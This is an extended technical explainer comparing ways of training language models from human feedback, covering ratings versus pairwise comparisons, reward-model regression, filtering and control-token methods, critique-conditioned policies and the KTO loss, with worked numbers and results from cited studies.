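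These corrections need many ratings from each person, so a company can apply them to its paid annotators but not to a user who presses thumbs-down once and never rates again. A comparison removes the effect of a person's strictness without needing their past ratings, which may be its most useful property for feedback from strangers.

Ratings and comparisons can also lead to different conclusions about the same answers. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate chatbot responses from 1 to 7 and, independently, compare the same responses in 500 pairs. They then counted the higher-rated response in each pair as the winner. This result matched the direct comparison for only 40.6% of pairs.

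Most disagreements between the two methods involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, while the methods picked opposite winners in only 14.2%. When both named a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

People who use the same method also disagree. Bansal and colleagues found that one person's comparison matched the majority view of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called it a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and comparisons in their study match 63.1% of the time. Most of the apparent conflict between the methods could therefore be ordinary disagreement about close pairs. Consistent with this, Bansal and colleagues found that the conflicting pairs were closer in quality than the others.

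Some of the conflict may still come from the method. In one case, people who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who rated each response on its own marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The raters seem to have paid more attention to what the prompt required because they had nothing to compare the response to.

The ratings also produced more ties than the comparisons, 41% against 31%. About 80% of the responses scored above the middle of the scale, and people often gave the maximum of 7, so they could not rate a better answer any higher. A binary label has only two values, which makes it even harder to distinguish between good answers.

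Wang and colleagues observed the same limit in a newer set of responses. Three to five annotators rated both responses in each pair, then said which was better and by how much. When the two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the strength of a preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in ratings. A high correlation was partly to be expected, because the annotators compared the responses just after rating them.

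Agreement on the raw comparisons was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It is 0.878 in the published dataset because of how the team selected the data. They kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, and removed another 22% where the preferences averaged about zero. Many of the discarded pairs must have been close calls, where comparisons should have their greatest statistical advantage.

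### How much better?

In many annotation projects, people judge both which answer is better and by how much. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that "binary feedback" can recover a ranking more accurately than finer feedback. Binary feedback here means a comparison with two possible outcomes, without grades such as "strongly" and "somewhat", so the result does not apply to thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels.

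Even for comparisons, the proof depends on the strong assumption that the difference in quality between two items affects which one wins but not how strongly the winner is preferred. Under this assumption, the grade is pure noise once the winner is known, so discarding it is bound to help.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, start from nearly the opposite assumption. They treat a grade as an estimate of the share of people who would prefer the first response, so "slightly better" might stand for 75% and a tie for 50%. If z is that share and Δ is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

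−z log σ(Δ) − (1 − z) log σ(−Δ).

If two responses are labelled a tie but the reward model's scores for them differ by 0.8, the loss is 0.77. Equal scores would give 0.69, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can't use ties. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on finer grades of preference were more accurate, and including a certain proportion of ties also helped. They note that Meta collected four grades for Llama 3 but merged the two strongest and discarded the pairs with the other two.

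The data from human annotators fit Liu and colleagues' assumption better. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the two responses' helpfulness grades differed by three or four points in 93% of strong preferences, and most often by one point in slight preferences. The grades clearly contain information about quality, though careless annotators could produce grades that don't.

### Reward models trained on each kind of label

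Reliable labels are only useful if a model can learn from them. With ratings, the usual method is *regression*, which trains the reward model to predict the rating itself by reducing the squared error:

loss = (r(x, y) − rating)².

Kreutzer and colleagues trained one scorer by regression on their students' ratings and another with the Bradley–Terry formula on the comparisons. They then checked the scores against the number of edits each translation needed to match a reference. Better translations need fewer edits, so a good scorer's scores should have a strong negative correlation with the number of edits. The correlation was −0.22 for ratings and −0.13 for comparisons, both weak, as one would expect from so little data.

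Human error does not explain the difference. The researchers repeated the test with feedback simulated from reference translations, and the comparisons were no more useful than the human ones (the correlations were −0.26 and −0.13). The more likely causes are the small amount of data and how the scorer used it.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* is a much better test because the same annotators rated and compared the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of cases in which the reward model prefers the better one, averaged over four categories:

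| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss with a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, loss multiplied by the strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with the multiplied loss | 93.7 |

The multiplied loss is the ordinary loss times 1 if the annotators found one response "slightly better", 2 if "better" and 3 if "much better". A pair with a loss of 0.37 counts as 1.11 if one response was "much better". Multiplying the loss closed most of the gap between the comparisons and the ratings, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses all the information in the annotations.

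Using both kinds of data worked better than using either alone, though only by 0.7 points. Then moving the model's weights further in the direction that the comparisons had moved them raised the score to 94.1. Written reasons were less useful. A model trained to explain its choice in the annotators' words scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained only to name the winner scored 90.0.

Ratings do not convert well into comparisons. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues treated the higher-rated response in each pair as the winner and trained Bradley–Terry models on the result, but the models were disappointing. Two answers can both deserve a 3 even if one is preferable, and converting the ratings loses that preference.

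Smaller models show a much larger gap. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 chat models with up to about 10 billion parameters on the same two datasets. Regression did better than Bradley–Terry for 37 of them and scored 13 points higher on average across all 40. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, regression scored 83.2 and Bradley–Terry 68.7.

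The comparison was uneven, however. The regression models trained for two passes over ratings of five qualities, and the researchers then used human comparisons to choose how to combine the five predictions into one score. The Bradley–Terry models trained for a single pass, without strength of preference or ties. One pass over 6,766 pairs in batches of 64 is only about 106 updates.

Several Bradley–Terry models scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they had hardly learned the task. Ahrabian and colleagues also report more overfitting and instability with this method. They suggest that the gap between the methods is smaller for stronger base models, but it was still nearly 16 points for Gemma 2 9B, the model with the highest regression score. The study is good evidence that regression is easier to get right with a small dataset and a small model, but it doesn't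 prove that ratings contain more information than comparisons.

The evaluation method can also favour one kind of training. Bansal and colleagues trained two reward models on labels from GPT-3.5, one on ratings and one on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. People judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When they judged by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When they gave ratings, the gains were 4.3 points for the comparison-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained one. A team that both trains and evaluates with comparisons may therefore overestimate the benefit of training on them. This bias cannot explain the RewardBench results, because ratings did better there even though the test is made up of comparisons.

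The kind of task matters as well. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) compared a model that learns to tell good answers from bad ones with a model that only imitates good ones, using both to rank candidate answers. For summaries, where quality is a matter of degree, the model trained on comparisons did far better. On tasks with right and wrong answers, such as writing code that passes tests, there was little difference.

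Their explanation is that imitation must either use only the very best examples, which are few, or copy many mediocre ones. This problem disappears when every correct answer is equally good. They caution that their code models had already seen a lot of Python, which made imitation unusually strong. They also caution that a study of maths problems with much less training data found a larger benefit from learning to recognise correct answers.

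Askell and colleagues call the right-or-wrong tasks "binary", but they trained on pairs there too, so these results don't compare single labels with comparisons. Another of their experiments comes closer. They first trained the models on millions of pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on a small set of comparisons. In one version of the first stage, the model learned that A is better than B, while in the other it learned separately that A is good and B is bad, which amounts to labelling single responses.

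The good-or-bad version prepared the models better. After further training on 500 comparisons, their accuracy was about 5% higher, and after 5,000 it was about 2% higher. Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order that it has to unlearn when the next task ranks things differently. Coarse labels may even be preferable for a first stage of training, at least if comparisons follow.

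The most direct test of unpaired binary labels is in an appendix to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. Researchers at Meta converted a public dataset of helpfulness comparisons into single responses labeled good or bad. They trained one reward model as a classifier on these labels and another on the full pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. On unseen comparisons, the classifier's accuracy was about 3% lower than the pairwise model's, and the gap became marginal after more than 100,000 training samples.

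This is encouraging for anyone with a large collection of clicks. It shows that a model can learn to rank answers to one prompt without seeing two answers to the same prompt in training. It also suggests that the statistical disadvantage of single labels matters less once there are enough of them, since a reward model learns general features of good answers and doesn't have to measure each answer separately.

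But the labels were converted from comparisons, not collected as real thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The annotators had seen both responses, so their strictness applied equally to both and didn't affect the labels. The conversion also removed the prompt problem, because keeping the winner or the loser at random gives every prompt the same 50% chance of a good label. User clicks aren't balanced this way. In the cooks' example, if users saw the better and the worse answer equally often, they would approve 28% of the answers about the burnt cake and 72% of those about the sourdough.

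## Training on approved responses and on marked responses

A team with answers that people have labeled good or bad can fine-tune a model on them without training a reward model. It can discard the bad answers and run SFT on the rest, or it can put each answer's label in front of it and run SFT on them all. Both methods use the ordinary SFT loss, so they require little change to an existing SFT setup.

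### Keeping the approved answers

Filtering works in rounds. The policy generates answers, people or automatic checks label them, SFT trains the policy on the approved ones, and the new policy generates the next batch.

Suppose the policy gives the cook's Answer A a probability of 0.4 and Answer B 0.6, and users approve A 80% of the time and B 30%. Out of 1,000 answers, users approve 320 copies of A and 180 of B, so A makes up 64% of the training set. A policy that fits this set exactly gives A a probability of 0.64. Two more rounds raise it to 0.83 and then 0.93.

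In general, one round turns the policy π into

π(y | x) × P(good | x, y) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the approval rate for the prompt as a whole. This looks like the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, and it is a case of it. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, prove that this policy is optimal when the reward is log P(good | x, y) and β is 1. Every further round multiplies by P(good | x, y) again, so n rounds correspond to a β of 1/n. The penalty keeps weakening, and in the end the policy gives only the answer with the highest approval, even if users like another one almost as much. A method with its own KL penalty, such as SuperHF, can slow this down.

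Filtering is also a simple form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE multiplies ∇ log π(y | x) by the reward. If the reward is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, a good answer gets the SFT update and a bad one gets no update. Bad answers still lose probability as good ones gain it, because the probabilities must add up to one. When answers are sampled from the current policy, rewards of 1 and 0 move the policy in the same average direction as rewards of +1 and −1, though the individual updates differ.

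After the first step, the samples come from a slightly outdated policy and the match is no longer exact. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves, based on work by Qin and Springenberg, that SFT on the good answers still raises a lower bound on the expected approval. Let u be the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one. The expected approval is the average of u over the old policy's answers, with bad answers counted as zero. The bound follows because u is never smaller than 1 + log u. The two are equal at u = 1, but at u = 2 the lower bound is only 1.69, which is a reason to draw new samples before the policy has moved far.

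Ignoring the bad answers makes training stable. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) explains what can happen when a fixed dataset also contains answers with a reward of −1. Cutting the probability of such an answer from 0.6 to 0.06 improves the objective by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.006 adds another 2.3. The objective can keep improving this way without limit, so the updates can eventually wreck the model. Without the negative term, the objective has a maximum and training settles there.

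Training only on approved responses wastes the labels on rejected ones. In the cook's example, that is half of the 1,000 labels. The waste is greatest on hard prompts, where Le Roux and colleagues note that there may be few good answers to find. If the policy writes four answers to a prompt and each has a 50% chance of approval, the prompt has a 94% chance of supplying at least one training example. With a 5% chance per answer, that falls to 19%. The training data is therefore biased towards easy prompts. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes the same bias in maths training.

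When the feedback comes from users' clicks, "easy" can just mean that they are easy to please. In the earlier example, the filter would keep more of the worse sourdough answers than of the better burnt-cake answers.

*Best-of-n* selection avoids this because it keeps the highest-scoring answer to every prompt, even if that score is low. SFT on these answers is called *expert iteration*, and RAFT is a version of it. But best-of-n selection needs scores for several answers to the same prompt, so it usually requires a reward model.

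### FeedME

OpenAI used filtering in commercial models before ChatGPT. Its method, FeedME, was SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. This turns the rating into a binary label, since answers rated 6 are excluded just as those rated 1 are. The answers came from a mix of previously trained models, so the new model could learn from answers better than its own.

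OpenAI trained DaVinci002 with FeedME and the next model, DaVinci003, with a reward model and PPO. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared the two. With four examples in the prompt, DaVinci002 correctly classified 91.6% of 250 restaurant and business reviews, compared with 87.2% for DaVinci003. Without examples, DaVinci003's accuracy was more than 30% higher than DaVinci002's. DaVinci003 was also much better at rhyme, but it was wordier. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it wrote 42 words on average, compared with 23 for DaVinci002.

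This is weak evidence about the two training methods. OpenAI may have changed other things between the models, and Scale, a data-labelling company, had supplied the human feedback for DaVinci003.

### Marking the answers

The other method keeps the bad answers. Each training example starts with a *control token*, "good" or "bad", and the model learns to write the answer that follows:

loss = −log π(y | x, label).

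In use, the developer always supplies "good". (The KTO paper tests this method under the name conditional SFT.)

In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, A makes up 64% of the approved set and 16% of the rejected set. A model that fits the data exactly therefore gives A a probability of 0.64 after "good" and 0.16 after "bad". Filtering also gives A a probability of 0.64, so with unlimited data, including the rejected answers in training would not change what the model produces after "good", which is how it is used.

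Training on rejected answers as well as approved ones can help when data is limited, because the same network learns from both. Rejected answers still contain useful facts and language, and their contrast with approved answers can make it easier to learn which features go with approval. But the model has to use the token that marks each answer as approved or rejected. If it ignores the token, it learns to imitate good and bad answers alike, and A's probability stays at 0.4.

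In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used control tokens from the start of pretraining. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, and automatic scorers labelled each sentence or line of code. For offensive language, the average score of the model's output was 0.0011 with control tokens, compared with 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining.

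They also tried filtering out low-scoring documents. Filtering led to fewer violations of a Python style guide, but control tokens offered one of the best trade-offs between clean output and general ability on all three tasks. That advantage may be smaller in fine-tuning, because a model that already writes well loses less when developers delete text than a model that is still learning the language.

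Two other methods extended the idea. Quark (2022) sorts the model's answers into several groups by reward, gives each group its own token and repeats the process with new answers. Chain of Hindsight (2023) replaces the token with a phrase and puts good and bad answers together in one training text.

### The AlpacaFarm comparison

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared filtering and marking with methods that use a reward model. They wanted to know whether researchers could compare training methods using simulated annotators, then apply the best method with real annotators.

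All the methods started from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. This model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions. Sixteen crowd workers, selected from 34 for their agreement with the researchers, picked the better answer in each pair, at a total cost of $3,000.

The simulated annotators were 13 combinations of a prompt and a model (GPT-4, ChatGPT or DaVinci003). They agreed with the majority of three humans 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another human. For the training data, the team also reversed a quarter of the simulated choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. A thousand simulated judgements cost $6, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones.

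The score is the percentage of 805 instructions on which annotators preferred the model's answer to DaVinci003's. In the first column of results, simulated annotators supplied both the training data and the verdicts, and in the second, humans did:

| Method | Use of the comparisons | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Trains a reward model, then the policy | 46.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO | Trains the policy on the pairs | 46.8 | – |
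| Best-of-1024 | Trains a reward model, which picks an answer at use | 45.0 | 50.7 |
| Expert iteration | SFT on the reward model's picks | 41.9 | 45.7 |
| SFT, 52,000 demonstrations | None | 39.2 | 40.7 |
| SFT, 10,000 demonstrations (starting model) | None | 36.7 | 44.3 |
| Binary FeedME | SFT on the winners | 36.6 | 37.9 |
| Quark | SFT on the answers with the highest rewards | 35.6 | – |
| Binary reward conditioning | SFT on winners marked good and losers marked bad | 32.4 | – |

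The margins of error are about 1.7 points. Filtering made no difference in the simulation and made the model worse with human data. Marking did even worse. Quark used a reward model, but the version that worked best in early tests trained only on the top group of answers, so it was closer to filtering than to marking.

The simulated and human rankings matched closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would be a perfect match). This figure includes outside models such as GPT-4 and the original LLaMA, whose places were easy to predict. For the six models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, and the only disagreement was over which of the two SFT models was better. They left Quark and reward conditioning out of the human test because both had done badly in development, so the evidence against marking comes entirely from simulated annotators.

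The simulation was more useful for choosing a training method than for training a final model. In human evaluation, the PPO model trained on simulated choices won 43% of the time, about the same as the starting model. Training on choices from a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator raised this to 50%, but it didn't reproduce the over-optimisation seen with both human data and the noisy simulated data, where win rates rose and then fell as training continued.

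### Why the simple methods trailed

Dubois and colleagues suggest that learning a reward model may be an important ingredient. The set-up also made things hard for methods without one.

Binary FeedME filters answers much less strictly than OpenAI's FeedME. FeedME kept only answers with top marks, while binary FeedME kept the better of two answers from the same 7-billion-parameter model, even if both were poor. Choosing the best of n answers moves a policy by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two answers and 1.84 for the 16 used in expert iteration. The starting model had already learned from answers written by DaVinci003, so its own answers may have been worse training data.

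Training a reward model also made more use of the same judgements. Binary FeedME trained on 10,000 winning answers, but for expert iteration the reward model could choose from 320,000 new answers to 20,000 further instructions. Expert iteration still beat the starting model by only 1.4 points in the human test, within the margin of error. Using the reward model to pick answers directly gained 6.4 points, so one round of SFT evidently passed on little of what the reward model had learned.

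Reward conditioning had a different problem. The random reversals put at least a quarter of the "good" tokens in the simulated data before the answer that the annotator had judged worse. A model can easily ignore a token that unreliable, and if it does, half of the answers it imitates are the worse ones.

Part of PPO's lead probably comes from its longer answers, too. The crowd workers preferred the longer answer 62% of the time. Selecting the best of 16 raised the average length from 278 to 570 characters, and PPO's answers were longer still.

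### Filtering with fresh answers and reliable labels

Filtering does much better when the policy keeps writing new answers and the labels are accurate. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, ran RAFT on maths problems, with a program marking each answer right or wrong. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems and trained on the correct ones. These are the average scores on three benchmarks:

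| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE, rewards of +1 and −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ adds PPO's limit on updates and a correction for slightly outdated samples. It came within a point of GRPO on both models while training only on correct answers.

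As the formula predicts, RAFT++'s choice of tokens quickly became less varied. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, but then it slowed down and GRPO overtook it. When Xiong and colleagues loosened the upper limit on updates, the policy stayed more varied and did better late in training.

Training on wrong answers helped only sometimes. REINFORCE improved markedly when the team left out problems on which all four answers were wrong, and they conclude that GRPO outperforms REINFORCE mostly because it ignores such problems. One explanation they offer is that a wrong final result is too coarse a signal, since most of the steps that led to it may have been correct.

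Other studies also report a loss of variety but disagree about the remedy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct answers raised the chance that a single attempt would succeed but lowered the chance that at least one of many would. Training only on wrong answers raised both chances. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that using either kind alone harmed reasoning, and that the success of training only on wrong answers was limited to certain models.

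Filtering is still used as a first stage. *CUA-Master* (2026), which trains agents to operate a computer, adds newly verified task recordings to the training set each round and restarts SFT from the same base model, which prevents drift from accumulating. It then uses reinforcement learning to improve the agents after SFT plateaus.

### Marking with a written critique

Luo and colleagues updated marking by replacing the "good" or "bad" token with the feedback itself. Their *feedback-conditional policy* learns to write an answer after reading the critique that the answer received, so a critique such as "correct, but wordy" need not be converted into a score. When the trained model is used, the developer supplies a wholly positive critique.

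Training has two stages. In the offline stage, the model is trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on existing answers, each preceded by its critique. In the online stage, the model writes new answers after being prompted with a positive critique, and a reviewer comments on each one. The model is then trained on each answer paired with the reviewer's comment, so a bad answer becomes an example of what follows a negative critique, even though a positive one prompted it.

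The researchers started from Qwen2.5-7B and used GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. It also supplied the numerical scores for GRPO, so both methods had the same source of feedback:

| Training | Five maths benchmarks | Three general reasoning benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| SFT on correct answers | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| Critiques, offline | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| SFT on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
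| Critiques, offline then online | 38.7 | 47.8 |

On fixed data, marking was slightly worse than filtering, as in AlpacaFarm. With new answers and new critiques, marking matched reinforcement learning. The model responded to the critique, and learning from bad answers had not stopped it from giving good ones. On one maths benchmark, the offline version scored 68.5% after a positive critique and 17.1% after a negative one.

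Luo and colleagues relied to some extent on a verifier, scores and filtering in their experiments, although they present their method as needing none of these. For the offline stage, they dropped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, then took one right and one wrong answer for each remaining problem, which requires a way to check answers. They also used GPT-5-nano's scores to find the positive critiques.

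Conditioning on text has its own problems. When the positive critiques included praise for being concise, answers got shorter from round to round and training became unstable, so the team had to remove critiques that mentioned length. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained on critiques may learn to follow wrong critiques as readily as right ones.

The method also worked with cruder comments. In a shorter run, the average maths score rose from the starting model's 27.0 to 32.8 with casual remarks in the style of a user, and to 35.3 with critiques in the style of a professional reviewer. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment in the same response, so the casual remarks were probably better informed than a real user's would be.

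Relying on comments from real users would also slow the repeated rounds, because the team would have to release each new version and wait for people to use it.

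## Loss functions for good and bad labels

Filtering ignores rejected answers, and marking only teaches the model which answers were rejected. A loss function can also use a bad label directly, by making the rejected answer less probable, but training can then keep lowering that probability without limit. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known method that avoids this, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation. It trains the policy on binary labels, without a reward model or preference pairs, and limits how much any one label can change the policy.

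### The KTO loss, step by step

KTO starts from the same quantity as DPO. The *implied reward* of an answer measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

r(x, y) = log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

If training raises the probability of the cook's Answer A from 0.10 to 0.74, the answer's implied reward is 2. An answer that becomes less probable has a negative implied reward.

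DPO would now subtract the implied reward of the losing answer. KTO's answers are labelled individually and have no paired answer, so it subtracts a *reference point*, z₀, instead. In theory, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implied reward of the answers the policy would give. Calculating it exactly would require generating new answers, which is slow, so KTO estimates it from the answers already in the training batch. It matches each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative.

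Suppose a batch contains the oven question, the burnt cake and the sourdough name. If the three mismatched pairs have implied rewards of 1.1, 0.6 and −0.2, z₀ is 0.5 for all three prompts.

The reference point, z₀, rises when the policy changes in ways unrelated to the prompt. If training makes all cheerful text more probable, a cheerful answer about cake also becomes a more probable reply to the oven question. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the policy must therefore learn what makes an answer good for its own prompt. However, each training step treats z₀ as a constant, so z₀ affects only the size of the step.

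The last part of the formula turns the distance from the reference point into a loss:

- for an answer labelled good, loss = λ_good × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]
- for an answer labelled bad, loss = λ_bad × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

The λs are weights, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. With both weights at 1, β at 0.1, an implied reward of 2 and a reference point of 0.5, σ(0.1 × (2 − 0.5)) = σ(0.15) ≈ 0.54. The loss is 0.46 if the answer is labelled good and 0.54 if it is labelled bad. The training step then makes the answer more probable if the label is good and less probable if it is bad.

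The size of the step is proportional to βσ(1 − σ), which is 0.025 here, close to its maximum. If the implied reward were 60 above the reference point, the step would be about a hundredth as large. A 300-token answer reaches that margin once each token has become about 22% more probable.

The curve comes from *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky decisions. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, care less about each extra dollar as the amount grows, and feel losses more than gains. For the median person in their experiments, a loss counted 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. KTO keeps the reference point and the levelling off, but uses σ instead of the original power function, which made training numerically unstable.

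Loss aversion is optional, and the default weights of 1 leave it out. Ethayarajh and colleagues also say that people almost certainly judge text differently from monetary gambles. So although the formula came from prospect theory, only experiments can show whether it works.

### Weights for unequal numbers of labels

The main use of the weights is to correct for having many more labels of one kind. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

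(λ_good × number of good examples) / (λ_bad × number of bad examples)

is between 1 and 1.5. With 1,000 good answers and 10,000 bad ones, and λ_bad at 1, λ_good should be between 10 and 15.

This range favours good examples, which is the opposite of loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues say this is probably because most benchmarks reward producing good answers more than avoiding bad ones. They suggest that putting more weight on bad examples may work better for preventing toxic output. The best ratio also depended on the data. It was 4:3 on a mixture of three human-feedback datasets and 1:1 on the UltraFeedback dataset.

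### Experiments with split comparisons

Public feedback datasets mostly contain comparisons. To get binary labels, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair and labelled the winner good and the loser bad, an assumption they call naive. They trained models with DPO on the n pairs and with KTO on the resulting 2n labelled answers.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* compares KTO with DPO on four Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and three Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the kind of answers used for SFT. After SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. DPO without SFT produced much longer responses, some of which contained whole invented conversations.

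The ties between the smaller models are weak evidence about KTO. Up to 7 billion parameters, none of the methods improved much on SFT alone, so any differences between them would have been small.

The team also tested an even cruder method, an offline version of PPO that gave every winner a reward of +1 and every loser −1, with no reward model and no new responses. It matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama. PPO's limit on updates, which the team had loosened, restrained the negative rewards by removing the benefit of lowering a bad answer's token probability below a quarter of the reference model's. However, the method was sensitive to its settings, and training was sometimes unstable.

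SLiC and training with control tokens both did significantly worse than DPO and offline PPO at 13 billion parameters and above. SLiC needs pairs of answers, which PPO with dummy rewards does not, so in these tests the form of the loss mattered more than whether it compared two answers directly.

The most striking result came from a 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr-β-SFT, after one pass over UltraFeedback, whose feedback comes from AI:

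| Training | School maths (GSM8K) | Mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 6.4 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 11.6 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 12.1 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 9.7 |
| KTO, logarithmic loss | 42.5 | 43.2 | 7.4 |
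| KTO, loss that never levels off | 42.0 | 6.1 | 10.3 |

KTO beat DPO by 13.5 points on school maths, and it kept most of that advantage when trained on only one answer from each pair, which halved its data. DPO did better on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, scoring 36.5 to KTO's 31.2.

All the maths scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 problems. If so, each score has a margin of error of about 7 points. With that margin, the lead over DPO is probably real, but the 4-point drop from fixing the reference point at zero could be due to chance. The levelling off clearly matters, since removing it ruined the model's reasoning score.

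Ethayarajh and colleagues also trained Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by people. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own in 65.2% of cases, compared with 60.0% for DPO. KTO still won 63.1% when trained on only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The margins of error were almost 4 points, so these differences were not significant. In 214 comparisons for each model, human judges preferred KTO's answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a significant difference.

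In another test, the team threw away 90% of the good examples at random, leaving one for every ten bad ones, and set λ_good to 13.33. The resulting Llama 7B model still did better than the one trained with DPO on all the pairs.

These experiments show that KTO can learn without seeing both answers to a prompt. They are weaker evidence that it can learn from users' clicks, because most of the labels were made from comparisons. The preferred answer in each pair was labeled good and the other bad. Even when answers were then discarded at random, every prompt had the same chance of keeping a good label, which would not be true of feedback from real users. Later studies have often made labels in the same way. For example, *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) split its pairs to train KTO on emotional-support conversations.

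### Why less information might work better

Splitting a comparison into separate labels loses information, since a label no longer records which answer the winner beat. Surprisingly, KTO can still do better than DPO on such data, and Ethayarajh and colleagues offer some theoretical reasons.

KTO and DPO respond differently to labelling mistakes. Suppose a labeller accidentally marks a terrible answer as good, and the other examples teach the policy to avoid answers like it. Once β(r − z₀) has fallen to −4, KTO's step for this label is only 0.018β. A DPO pair with the labels reversed and the same score of −4 gets a step of 0.98β, so the mistake still has a large effect on DPO training but almost none on KTO training. However, KTO also learns little from correct examples that are hard for the policy to fit. A lower β and more passes over the data can reduce this underfitting.

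Another reason is how the two losses handle disagreement between labellers. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer A to B, the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.8, and β is 0.5. The optimal DPO policy multiplies the ratio of A to B by (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, which raises A's probability only to 0.36, so it still usually gives B, the answer most labellers like less. With equal weights, the optimal KTO policy always gives A.

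Whether this is an advantage depends on the purpose. The KL penalty is meant to make DPO cautious. KTO's solution always gives the other 40% an answer they like less, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that following the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

They also point out that a policy can fit comparisons perfectly without satisfying people as much as possible, because comparisons have no zero point. This argument assumes that satisfaction follows KTO's curve.

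Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback consists of binary labels, especially if one kind of label is rare. They expect DPO to do better when comparisons are clean and consistent, because KTO may underfit.

### One reference point for every prompt

A batch-wide reference point cannot correct for prompts whose users are hard to please. In the earlier example, 38% of people approve of the better answer about the burnt cake, while 62% approve of the worse name for the sourdough starter. With equal weights, 100 labels on the cake answer push its probability up 38 times and down 62 times, and 100 labels on the sourdough name do the reverse. KTO therefore makes the better answer less probable and the worse one more probable. Changing the weights or z₀ does not help, because both prompts share them.

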